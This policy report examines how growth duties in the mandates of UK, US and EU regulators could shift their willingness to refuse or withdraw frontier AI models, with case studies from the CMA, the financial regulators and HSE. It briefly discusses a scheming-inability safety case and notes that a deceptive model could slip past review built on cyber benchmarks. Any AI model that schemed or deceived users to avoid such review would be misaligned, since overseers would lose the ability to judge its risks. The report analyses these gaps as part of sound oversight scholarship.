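# Growth and competitiveness duties in the mandates of AI oversight bodies

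## What are growth duties, and what would it mean to refuse a frontier AI model?

A growth duty is a legal duty on a regulator to take account of economic growth in its work. The best-known example is section 108 of Britain's Deregulation Act 2015, which obliges regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". According to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026), the duty covers 61 bodies, including those responsible for medicines, workplace safety, civil aviation and communications.

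Other governments pursue similar aims by different means. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", and the European Union amended its AI Act the following month, citing simplification. This report uses "competitiveness mandate" for any instruction, in law or policy, that an oversight body support growth, innovation, industry or national advantage. Such mandates matter most when a public body would have to refuse a model, either by barring its release or by ordering the company to withdraw it.

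### What a mandate contains, and how hard each part binds

A regulator's mandate is everything it is meant to do under the law and government policy. For example, the UK's Food Standards Agency has functions, which are the jobs that legislation gives it, such as enforcing hygiene rules for meat. Its overriding objective is to protect public health. Its duties, including the growth duty, govern how it carries out its functions. Ministers can add guidance. Most British regulators make decisions at arm's length from government, but each works with a sponsoring department that sets policy in its field.

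A competitiveness mandate can enter at any of these levels. Its usual forms, from weakest to strongest legal force, are a steer, a duty to have regard to competitiveness, a secondary objective and a co-equal objective. A decision deadline can be stricter than any of these, but it only limits how long the body can take to decide.

A steer is a minister's formal statement of the priorities a regulator should follow. According to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026), regulators take account of their steer while they deliver their statutory duties, which implies that the statute takes precedence if the two conflict. The UK government's *Growth placed at the heart of regulators’ remit*, a press release of October 2025, presents the steer to the Competition and Markets Authority as a success. Pressure from ministers can be effective even when it has little legal force. In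 December 2024 the Prime Minister and two colleagues wrote to 17 regulators, four of which had no formal growth duty, asking each for five pro-growth reforms. By March 2025 the government could publish a list of what the regulators had agreed to do. A planned bill would also give steers a statutory basis, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*.

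A body with a legal duty to "have regard to" growth must consider it, but the duty does not dictate the result. The courts take a similar view of the related "due regard" duties in equality law. In a judgment that the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland reproduces as a guide for public bodies, the court left the authority to decide how much weight to give competing factors, unless its assessment was unreasonable or irrational. A regulator can therefore consider growth, give it little weight and still refuse a model. The UK government's *Growth Duty* (2024), the statutory guidance on section 108, allows for this outcome.

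A secondary objective requires the body to pursue growth, rather than only consider it, so far as its primary objectives allow. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave Britain's two main financial regulators such an objective, requiring them to advance competitiveness and growth "so far as reasonably possible". The objective matters most where two courses of action protect consumers equally well, because the regulator then has a legal reason to choose the one that does more for growth. If only one course protects them, the primary objective should prevail.

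A co-equal objective removes that ranking, so the body has to settle each conflict itself. Some witnesses to the Lords committee wanted to go this far and make growth a primary duty of regulators. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, already works with something similar. Its mission statement, printed under *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), lists national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, along with "strategic technology leadership", without ranking them. Although the mission statement is not a statute, it sets out for staff what counts as doing the job well.

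Deadlines work differently, because there is nothing to weigh. Businesses mainly asked the Lords committee for faster decisions, which need not be laxer ones. The effect on safety depends on what happens by default when time runs out. A deadline mostly puts pressure on staff if an application fails unless the regulator approves it, but if the product goes ahead unless the regulator objects, every unfinished test favours the developer. The American order of June 2026 comes close to this second arrangement. Developers may volunteer a model for government review up to 30 days before wider release, but the order authorises no licensing or preclearance, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). When the period ends, the company can release the model whatever the reviewers have found, unless some other law prevents it.

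### Frontier models, safety cases and refusal

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Much of the difficulty in regulating these models comes from their generality. A medicines regulator can usually weigh a drug against the condition it treats, but a frontier model has no fixed list of uses. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also says that AI's full potential is still unclear. Both the possible harm from a model and the benefit lost by refusing it are therefore open-ended.

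Much of the debate about releasing frontier models concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made safety cases part of their safety frameworks, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the method, finds that AI researchers' versions differ considerably from established practice in those industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the methods for building safety cases as nascent, and leaves open whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all.

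It is not even clear how much safety cases influence decisions inside the companies. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. A public body that asks for a safety case may receive an argument that no one has yet relied on to decide on a release.

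Refusal here means a public body's decision that a model may not be released, or must be withdrawn or restricted. It differs from a request for more work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new governing institutions, describes a "release gate" at which a regulator unconvinced by the tests could require further tests, extra safeguards or retraining. The model could still be released after such demands, although a long enough series of them would have much the same effect as a refusal.

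Events in June 2026 gave the term a real example. On 12 June Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that two weeks later the government eased the restrictions but kept control over which companies could have access. On 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions after a review. Anthropic said the directive had not specified the security concern. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a transparent statutory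 process "grounded in technical facts".

The refusal threshold is the level of risk, and the strength of evidence for it, at which a body would in practice refuse a model. A body might refuse a model over a modest risk that several laboratories have confirmed, but not over a far larger risk supported only by a single ambiguous test. The threshold depends on how a body behaves, not just on its legal powers, so two bodies with identical powers can have very different thresholds.

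### Who could stop a model today

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but has no power to refuse one. The website where its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes it as a research organisation within a government department. The Commons committee lists "Power to stop" among the gaps in British arrangements, alongside the lack of statutory powers for access to models. In October 2026 the government put forward a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This would narrow the gap in access but would not create a power to stop a model. The growth duty does not yet apply to AISI, because it covers regulatory functions that a minister specifies by order, and a research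 organisation has none. If Parliament gave AISI a power to refuse models, ministers could bring that power under the duty.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through voluntary agreements with developers. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" unless Congress acts. Export control is the major exception, as Anthropic's experience shows, but it is an awkward tool for the purpose because it determines who may have a technology rather than whether the technology is safe to use.

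The European Union has the most explicit powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

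| Body | Main instrument | Could it stop a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Testing | No |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | No |
| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Yes, by restricting foreign access on national security grounds |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement of the AI Act | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Two opposing worries

The argument for giving an oversight body a growth goal begins with how regulators are blamed. The public knows whom to hold responsible when an approved product does harm, but nobody can name the people who died because a regulator rejected a product that would have saved them. Robert Colvile, director of the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, told the Lords committee that no official is promoted for saying yes to a company that later succeeds, while a failure brings a summons before a parliamentary committee. Junior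 officials told Dan Corry, who reviewed environmental regulation for the government, that the mere threat of judicial review could damage a career, though senior officials said they were trying not to be risk-averse. Lawrence Tallon, who runs the medicines regulator, wants missed chances to improve care to get as much thought as the risk of harm.

An oversight body in this position may refuse too much. With a frontier model, the losses could be large, because refusal blocks the valuable uses along with the dangerous ones. Making the body accountable for growth means that someone represents the people who would benefit from the model but have no part in the decision.

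The opposite worry is that a body with a growth goal will refuse too little. A developer can put a figure on a month's delay, but testers can seldom do the same for a rare catastrophe, so the body has a firmer estimate of the harm from refusing a model than of the harm from allowing it. The people who bear the risk may also have no say in the decision. Dame Julia Black, professor of law and regulation at Oxford, asked the Lords committee who bears the risk if something goes wrong. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professions, argued that regulators should not decide which dangers people must live with for the sake of growth, and asked the government for clear guidance. Ministers said that a stronger growth duty would help regulators to "err on the side of the reward". The committee concluded that the government had not made clear whether it wanted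 people to bear greater risks or only wanted regulators to be more open to new ideas.

For AI, some mistakes of this kind would be permanent. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, no regulator can recall the copies.

Corry thinks the conflict between growth and protection is overstated, because better processes can often serve both. The Commons committee makes a related argument that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. These points are persuasive for most of what regulators do, since clearer guidance and quicker paperwork do not reduce safety. They help less when a body must decide whether to refuse a finished model, with uncertain evidence and a company that wants an answer. The two worries are also, so far, claims about incentives. Such testimony makes them plausible, but only a record of decisions could show which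 error a given body is more likely to make.

### How a mandate can move the threshold

A competitiveness mandate can change an oversight body's threshold for refusing a model by affecting how much weight the body gives to costs, who must prove what, and which risks count.

Weight is the most obvious of these. Refusing a model can reduce revenue, slow research and benefit a rival country. The more weight a body gives these effects, the larger or more certain a risk must be before refusal looks justified. A duty to have regard to growth requires the body to consider them but lets it decide how much they matter, whereas a co-equal growth objective makes it hard to give them little weight.

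The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be while safety cases remain immature. Doubt leads to refusal if the developer has to show that its model is safe, but to release if the public body has to show that the model is dangerous. A growth duty can push the burden towards the public body without mentioning proof. Section 108 requires regulators to consider the importance of acting only when action is "needed", and a developer's lawyers could reasonably ask the regulator to demonstrate that need before it acts.

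A mandate can also change which dangers a body looks for. Under the American order, the National Security Agency uses benchmarks of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify for review. A model that is poor at hacking but unusually good at deceiving its users could therefore escape review, however strict the reviewers are.

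## What does the UK growth duty require, and how is it being strengthened?

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 places a growth duty on regulators whenever they exercise a function it covers. In carrying out this duty, they must consider how important it is for growth that they act only when needed and that any action they take is proportionate.

Parliament set no target, so a regulator can breach the duty only by failing to consider growth properly, not because output fell or a company lost money.

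The words about need and proportion matter more to a body that wants to stop a product. A ban may not be needed if the company has already withdrawn the product or another regulator has dealt with the danger. To act proportionately, a regulator should ask whether a warning or a limit on one use would be enough before it orders a withdrawal. The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 had already set out the principles that regulators should be proportionate and should target only cases where action is needed. Section 108, enacted in 2015, added the link to growth, which gave regulators an economic reason for restraint.

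The UK government's statutory guidance of May 2024 defines growth as sustainable growth in the whole UK economy over the medium to long term. This definition is broad enough for both sides of an argument about AI to use. A developer can argue that its model will raise productivity in every industry, and the regulator can answer that a serious accident would put businesses off AI for years.

### Which bodies the duty covers

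The duty had no practical effect until ministers used section 109 of the Act to specify which functions it covered, in the Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017. Because the Order works by function, a body can owe the duty in one part of its work and not in another. The duty does not cover local authorities' functions or devolved ones. It applies to a decision to refer a case to a prosecutor, but not to the prosecution itself or to the conduct of civil proceedings. A regulator that could ban an AI product with its own notice would therefore have to consider growth first, but if it needed a court order instead, the duty would not apply to its conduct of the case.

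A second Order in 2024 extended the growth duty to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. It excluded the competition powers that all three share with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), along with Ofcom's functions under the merger provisions of the Enterprise Act 2002.

Several bodies under the duty already make decisions about AI. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) polices the use of personal data to train and run models. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) deals with AI and robots in workplaces, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) deals with AI in medical devices. The CMA, which can examine AI companies' mergers and their conduct in digital markets, takes its direction on growth mainly from the ministerial steer of May 2025. The duty's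 scope is not obvious to outsiders. *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*, a National Audit Office press release from January 2026, includes setting out publicly which regulators are in scope among its listed steps.

AISI is outside the growth duty because the Act treats imposing requirements or restrictions, setting standards, giving guidance and enforcing any of these as regulatory functions only where legislation provides for them. No Act gives AISI such a function, so its advice does not count, even if it influences a developer as much as a regulator's guidance would. A statutory power to refuse models would count, because a refusal restricts an activity.

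### When growth and protection conflict

The text of the 2024 guidance protects regulators that put safety first. Under it, the growth duty does not excuse a breach of any other duty and is not meant to achieve growth at the expense of "necessary protections". The government leaves regulators to balance growth against their other duties, describing them as independent and best placed to do so. Regulators need only have regard to the guidance, and can depart from a provision they find irrelevant or outweighed if they record why.

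These assurances are strongest where a company has broken a rule. Officials argue in the guidance that non-compliance harms consumers and honest competitors, so enforcement supports growth. This reasoning applies poorly to frontier models because there are few settled rules about what makes them safe enough, and a developer could follow every rule and still build something dangerous. The regulator would then have to argue that a protection was "necessary" without a broken rule to point to.

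Another part of the guidance weighs more directly against refusing a model. It lists signs that a regulator supports innovation, including a focus on regulating the application of a technology "rather than the technology itself". This is sensible advice for most software, since a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's lending tool need different rules even if they run on the same model. But refusing a frontier model means regulating the technology itself, because the danger may lie in a capability that the model has in every application. A regulator could explain this and depart from the guidance, though its decision would be harder to defend than one that followed it.

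The duty can also change what a regulator decides. According to the guidance, a regulator may rely on it to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that it would otherwise have discounted. This gives a body whose founding statute mentions only safety a lawful reason to prefer the option that is better for business.

### Pressure without new law

Since March 2025 the government has changed the conditions in which regulators work more than it has changed their legal duties. In its Regulation Action Plan, published that month, it identified complexity, uncertainty and risk aversion as the main faults of regulation, and promised to cut the administrative cost by 25 per cent, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of the Parliament. According to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), by May 2026 regulators had delivered or were on track to deliver 55 of their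 61 commitments, and departments had identified about £2 billion of net annual savings.

The savings target covers only the cost of forms, reports and other ways of showing compliance, which a department can reduce while leaving the underlying rule in place. For example, the UK government expected the planning reforms to save businesses £272 million a year in administration. If the same accounting applied to a frontier AI regime, the cost of preparing a safety case would count against the target, but the sales a company lost because it was refused approval would not.

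In October 2025 the government launched a public dashboard of regulators' performance. According to a summary by Wired-Gov, businesses would be able to use it to review regulators and send their views directly to government. Ministers have also begun reviewing each of the main regulators against its performance indicators. They finished the first round by July 2026 and plan to hold reviews twice a year.

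A minister at one of these reviews cannot order a regulator to approve a product, but the reviews determine what a chief executive has to explain, and how often. Speed is easy to measure and a missed deadline shows up within months, whereas the accidents a regulator prevents don't appear in any figures. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, described the Action Plan as a clear expectation that regulators become less risk-averse, but wanted the Treasury and the business department to explain how regulation can support growth and manage risk at the same time. Without that explanation, regulators know they should take more risk, but not how much or in which areas.

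The UK government's most specific instructions are in *Growth Goals 26/27*, which covers 16 regulators. Departments drew up the goals where a regulator had no equivalent framework, and most goals specify results to achieve by a given date. Many are uncontroversial, such as the MHRA's goal of deciding 95 per cent of national medicines licensing applications within 210 days. Refusals count towards that target as well as approvals.

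The goals for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) go further. The government wants drones to fly routinely beyond the operator's line of sight for hospitals, emergency services, inspections and deliveries. To support this, the CAA should develop an approach to drone regulation and advice that "maximises the likelihood of approvals". Another passage, on faster approvals, is worded like a letter from a minister: "I expect to see demonstrable progress against them within six months."

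The phrase about approvals gives an official a written reason to approve a borderline application, while the drone goal contains no matching target for rejecting unsafe ones. The phrase can also be read more innocently. It comes in a sentence about helping operators navigate the requirements, and operators who understand the rules will submit better applications, so the CAA could approve more drones without lowering its standards. But the government wrote down the result it wanted when it could have asked for clearer advice or quicker decisions.

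For the bodies that deal with AI, the goals vary a good deal.

| Body | Work on AI | Relevant goal for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online safety and telecoms | Look for rules that stop telecoms companies benefiting from AI, and for gaps in consumer protection |
| ICO | Personal data | None yet; the government will agree goals later |
| HSE | AI and robots at work | Publish guidance on how health and safety law applies to them |
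| MHRA | AI in medical devices | Launch a new framework, and judge it by the number of AI devices reaching the UK market |
| CMA | Competition and consumer protection | Use the lightest and fastest tool that deals with the problem |

HSE's goal should help both sides, because companies that understand the law are more likely to follow it. The MHRA's measure is harder to defend because it counts devices that reach patients, so every rejection lowers the number, whether it was right or wrong. In digital markets and mergers, the CMA will also consider whether action by foreign authorities already deals with the harm in Britain. That makes sense for a global merger, but applying it to frontier models, most of which come from American companies, would make a British refusal depend on what US or EU authorities had already done.

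Statute still limits what a regulator can do to meet a goal. On supply chains, Ofgem says it is doing all it can within its duties as an economic regulator and would need explicit instruction from government to go further.

### The Regulating for Growth Bill

In the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, the government announced a bill to strengthen the growth duty. According to the Prime Minister's Office briefing *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the stronger duty would apply to a list of leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Environment Agency and Natural England. Ministers would gain a statutory power to issue steers defining what growth means in each regulator's field, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. The Bill would also create powers to relax rules temporarily for supervised trials.

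By July the government was describing the new duty as a requirement to "actively support economic growth" alongside core responsibilities, which goes further than a duty to have regard to growth. The reporting requirement would fill a gap, since the National Audit Office found that the departments lacked the data to show whether earlier efforts had affected growth.

The Bill was still only a proposal on 25 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026), so for now it has to be interpreted from ministers' descriptions rather than clauses. The Prime Minister and Chancellor have both changed since the King's Speech. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) records that in September the new Chancellor, John Healey, presented the Bill as the source of trial powers that would be ready to use in 2027.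 This emphasis may only reflect that delivery robots are easier to publicise than a statutory duty.

The government's briefing contradicts itself about whether regulators should put growth or their core duties first when the two conflict. The Prime Minister's Office offers the listed regulators a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth" without undermining their core functions, but on the next page it says regulators "must continue to prioritise their core duties".

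The most likely way to reconcile the two statements is to treat growth as a secondary objective, ranked below the core duties. The government's insistence that the Bill "is not about deregulation" supports this reading. But the briefing also promises to reduce "unnecessary risk aversion", which could change the core duties themselves. Suppose a regulator has always required two independent tests of a product, and a minister decides the second is unnecessary. The government would not regard dropping that test as undermining safety, although the regulator might. The core duties would still rank above growth in the statute, but the regulator's standard of adequate protection would be less strict.

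Steers would give ministers a regular way to make such judgments. The government also plans to use them to replace the single set of guidance that now applies to every regulator. This is reasonable because growth means different things in fisheries and in software. However, the assurance that growth should not come at the expense of necessary protections is in that guidance, not in section 108. Unless the Bill or each steer repeats it, regulators would lose the clearest official statement that they may put safety first.

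Some people who want reform think the new duty will achieve very little. Carr (2026) spent three years on proposals for a broader bill. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr welcomes the trial powers but expects the stronger duty to make an already complicated system worse. Officials once tried to count the duties on Natural England and gave up at 400. Most regulators Carr knows are already doing their utmost for growth, and could not do more without money or changes to their other duties. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr they had so many duties that one would always justify whatever they wanted to do.

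Carr is persuasive about Natural England, where one more duty among hundreds is unlikely to determine any decision. But the remark from the two chief executives suggests a different risk. If a long list of duties lets a regulator justify almost any decision, a stronger growth duty will be most useful to a regulator that already wants to approve something or is under pressure from a minister to approve it. A new AI regulator would also start with far fewer than 400 duties, so each would have more influence on its decisions.

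### Halting an AI product under the old and new duties

An invented case involving HSE, which the government has named as one of the Bill's leading regulators, shows where the change would matter. A company rents out warehouse robots, and a frontier model plans their movements. After a software update, robots at two sites nearly hit workers three times, though no one is injured. The company blames the layout of the sites and says a fix will take six weeks. Its customers say stopping the robots for that long would cost them several million pounds.

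Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice to halt an activity they believe involves a risk of serious personal injury. The current growth duty applies to this decision, and the guidance extends it to individual officers as well as the organisation. The inspector should therefore consider the customers' losses and whether something less than a halt would protect the workers.

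If HSE's engineers can reproduce the fault, the inspector stops the robots whatever the losses, because they could seriously injure someone. If the engineers cannot reproduce it, the company could put barriers between the robots and the workers, or run the robots more slowly. Growth and proportionality both favour these milder measures. The inspector could still stop the robots after deciding that no one understands the model's behaviour well enough to trust it near people. HSE would then have to show that it had considered the cost and had sensible grounds for the halt, but not that growth considerations supported it.

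Now suppose that Parliament has passed the stronger duty, and that a steer to HSE defines growth to include the rapid take-up of robotics. The reproducible fault leads to the same result, because the core duty and the legal test for a prohibition notice have not changed. In the uncertain case, however, HSE should now be actively looking for a way to keep the robots running, and the company's lawyers can quote the steer. The inspector may still order a halt, but that option now takes the most explaining. The inspector has to explain why barriers would not be enough, HSE may have to account for the halt in its growth report, and the minister can raise it at the next performance review.

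If barriers would protect the workers just as well, the new duty has improved the decision, because the warehouses keep working and nobody is less safe. The duty does harm only if the barriers protect workers less well and the inspector accepts them anyway. In a warehouse, HSE can usually find out by testing the barriers. With a frontier model, the regulator would more often be unsure whether an alternative was as safe, and would have fewer intermediate measures to choose from, particularly if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

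### The reformers' case

The growth duty rests on the idea that regulators give growth too little thought. In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former minister, place more of the blame on the government that makes the rules. They argue that governments face constant pressure to regulate, while the cost falls on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on the responsible department's budget. A department has to find the money if it wants to spend £100 million, but not if it imposes the same cost through a rule, so rules accumulate.

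They cite as evidence that the number of UK regulators has grown by more than 30 per cent since 2000, and that the number of words in force through Acts of Parliament grew by around 80 per cent between 2000 and 2020. These figures show that regulation has expanded, but not that it is excessive, because the length of an Act does not determine the cost it imposes. Their survey figure for small businesses is a better indication of harm, with the smallest firms spending around eighteen times as long per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms. The two do not oppose regulation in general, and they praise Open Banking, which made Britain's largest banks let customers share account data with rival services and had about 17 million users by April 2026.

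Their main proposal is to measure the substantive costs of rules as well as the paperwork costs, and to hold the total flat across the Parliament, starting from July 2024. Savings elsewhere would have to offset any new burdens. They would review major measures within five years and, after ten, consider whether to keep the most expensive rules. They also want regulators to have simpler duties, fewer functions and substantially fewer staff, with more freedom to recruit specialists.

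Ministers have adopted part of this. They restored the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit that challenges regulation, in the October 2026 Budget, and appointed William Sargent, who led it from 2005 to 2009, as its chair. But Business Quarter notes that the government's target still covers only administrative costs. Under the limit that Kingman and Vadera propose, a licensing system for frontier models would count as a new cost from the start, and ministers would have to remove other rules to make room for it.

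Their argument is strongest on responsibility. They want ministers to explain the trade-offs in public and to defend "proportionate risk-taking". A growth duty instead leaves the regulator to decide how much danger to accept and to take the blame if it is wrong. Officials would have less reason to be defensive if an elected minister had openly chosen the level of risk. For frontier AI, the minister would also need good advice about that risk, so the proposals on staffing matter. Freedom to pay for specialists would help a regulator judge a developer's safety case, but a substantial cut in staff could leave too few people to do so.

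## Do growth duties change what regulators enforce?

Growth duties have led many British regulators to change how they run their boards, write their impact assessments and describe their aims. It is much harder to tell whether the duties have changed what regulators allow, restrict or ban, because for years the government did not ask. The closest evidence concerns related pressures, from ministers on Britain's merger regulator and from deadlines on American drug reviewers.

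### What regulators say they did

In July and August 2025 the National Audit Office surveyed the regulators that the business department believed were under the growth duty. Of the 56 that responded, 40 (71 per cent) said they had done something differently because of the duty. The auditors did not check these answers, which the regulators gave while ministers were pressing them to show progress.

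Most of the changes were internal. Of the 40 regulators, 60 per cent had discussed the duty at their board, 38 per cent had changed their governance and 35 per cent had amended their decision criteria or internal reporting. Only 13 per cent had changed regulatory decisions, which is about five regulators, or one in eleven of those that responded. About three had stopped an activity.

Even a changed decision may have nothing to do with safety. Ofgem told the auditors that the duty contributed to its decision to bring forward £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission, which is not weaker enforcement. But the 13 per cent figure may be too low, because a regulator that has rewritten its criteria will reach different decisions later, and its staff may never attribute them to the duty.

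The business department's records don't show whether the growth duty has affected growth or protection. The department did not monitor the duty between 2017 and 2023, and ministers never used a power in the Enterprise Act 2016 to make regulators report on it. When the department tried voluntary reporting in 2024, only 18 of 60 regulators completed the return, and they gave few figures. Ten bodies on the department's list told the auditors that they were not under the duty, and the department agreed with two of them. Only four of the regulators' 1,084 appearances before parliamentary select committees since 2013 dealt with the duty.

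### Growth without guidance on trade-offs

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee concluded in May 2026 that the growth duty had had a limited impact. The evidence it heard suggests this was because regulators had decided for themselves how much growth should matter. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, said it had prioritised safety "above all else". The Information Commissioner saw no conflict between growth and his other responsibilities, and the head of the medicines regulator did not expect a stronger duty to change the agency's work much. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, feared that regulators would make the same decisions as before and describe them as good for growth.

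A government that wanted regulators to decide differently would have to specify which protections they could weaken, and by how much. The National Audit Office gives the example of mortgages, where looser affordability rules let more people buy a home but also mean that more of them will later lose it. Dan Corry told the Lords that politicians would rather leave such choices to the regulator, which he called "a recipe for confusion and chaos". Nearly half the regulators surveyed by the National Audit Office did not know how their sponsoring department defined growth.

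The Lords committee asked the government to set how much risk each regulator should accept and to rank conflicting objectives. A month later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Regulating for growth* (2026) reported that departments had completed only three of 16 strategic policy statements for the main regulators. The Treasury wanted regulators to be less risk-averse but had given no guidance on balancing growth against other duties and no example of how taking more risk would raise national income. Officials who gave evidence acknowledged the gap and promised to clarify the position by summer 2026.

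Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, warned the Lords that overly prescriptive direction could erode regulators' independence. But without clearer instructions, the growth duty's effect depends heavily on who runs each regulator, and an average across all regulators could show almost no effect even if a few had changed a great deal.

### The financial regulators' objective

The secondary objective Parliament gave Britain's two main financial regulators in 2023 is a better test of whether legal force matters. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the conduct of firms and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) makes sure banks and insurers can survive losses.

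The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee spent more than a year examining the results. Its 2025 report, *Growing pains*, found that risk aversion, regulatory uncertainty and inefficiency were holding the objective back (Mondaq, *Parliament committee says financial regulators are too risk averse*). The committee also found it far from clear that financial regulation has any link to growth in the wider economy (Seers and Gerace, 2025, *Financial regulators' growth goal thrown into doubt by UK lawmakers' report*).

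Peers disagreed about the objective when they debated the report in March 2026, according to the official record, the House of Lords' *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026). Lord Vaux called it a valuable stimulus that the regulators had taken seriously. Another committee member had expected "a piece of window dressing" but now thought the objective had led to a more intelligent discussion of risk. A third peer said the regulators had not yet done enough to act on it. Baroness Noakes, who chairs the committee, saw encouraging signs but no proof of a deep change in culture.

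The practical changes are easier to identify. In 2025 the PRA proposed deleting 37 reporting templates, and it expected this to save banks about £26 million a year. Woods (2026), who runs the PRA, sent the committee a progress letter in June 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026) lists items from the letter, including simpler capital rules for small domestic lenders, which start in 2027. The FCA plans to keep its headcount flat and its fee increases low.

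The PRA has also turned the industry down on capital rules. Mid-sized banks must still follow the international rules in full, and Baroness Noakes told the House that the PRA was unreceptive to a more flexible, judgment-based approach. The secondary objective did not force the PRA to relax these rules. Such an objective is supposed to let a regulator cut paperwork and simplify rules where it sees little danger, while defending the standards it considers essential. Critics can reasonably reply that the PRA is being too cautious about mid-sized banks.

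Even the friendlier changes are hard to attribute to the objective. The FCA and PRA began offering free help to would-be banks in 2013, and by 2023 Britain had gained 45 new retail banks, compared with 17 between 2002 and 2012. Nearly all of that happened before Parliament passed the objective. The official measures are little help because they cover almost only the regulators' own operations, such as how fast they process applications. Nobody knows what share of bank lending pays for productive investment, because the data do not exist.

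Companies' public statements about a regulator, including this testimony, are likely to contain too few complaints. Firms criticised the regulators more freely in private than in public, and the head of TheCityUK, an industry body, reported a fear that public critics would be treated more harshly in enforcement decisions.

### Mergers before and after the CMA's growth steer

The CMA publishes the outcomes of its merger investigations, including the mergers it blocks. It has no formal growth duty, so its record shows the effect of the government's growth steer and the political pressure around it. In January 2025 the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it wanted a "different strategic approach", a phrase quoted in Frontier Economics' *Tough on mergers, or just misunderstood*. Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, replaced him, and the government issued the growth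 steer in May.

The CMA investigates a merger briefly in phase 1, then in depth in phase 2 if the merger may substantially reduce competition. After phase 2 it can clear the deal, require remedies such as the sale of part of the business, or block it. The figures below come from the CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers considered | 848 | 1,037 | 881 |
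| Phase 1 investigations | 56 | 38 | 39 |
| Phase 2 investigations | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleared unconditionally at phase 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleared with remedies at phase 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocked | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Abandoned at phase 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Phase 2 investigations halved between 2023 and 2024, before the growth steer existed, and then fell by one. The number of blocked mergers is even less informative, because it has been between zero and three every year since 2005/06, according to Law Society figures for years ending in March. The rise from none in 2024/25 to two in 2025/26 does not show that the steer made the CMA stricter. One of the two was Spreadex's purchase of a rival betting company, Sporting Index, which the CMA had already blocked once and had to reconsider after an appeal, according to Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers*.

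The earlier stages of an investigation give a clearer signal. When the CMA has put serious concerns to the companies during phase 1, it holds an internal case review meeting before deciding what to do. The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom market insights* counts 32 of these meetings in 2023–24, 20 in 2024–25 and seven in 2025–26. Phase 1 cases fell much more slowly, from 54 to 41 to 32, so meetings fell from about 59 per cent of cases to 49 per cent and then 22 per cent. The sharpest drop came in the year the steer took effect.

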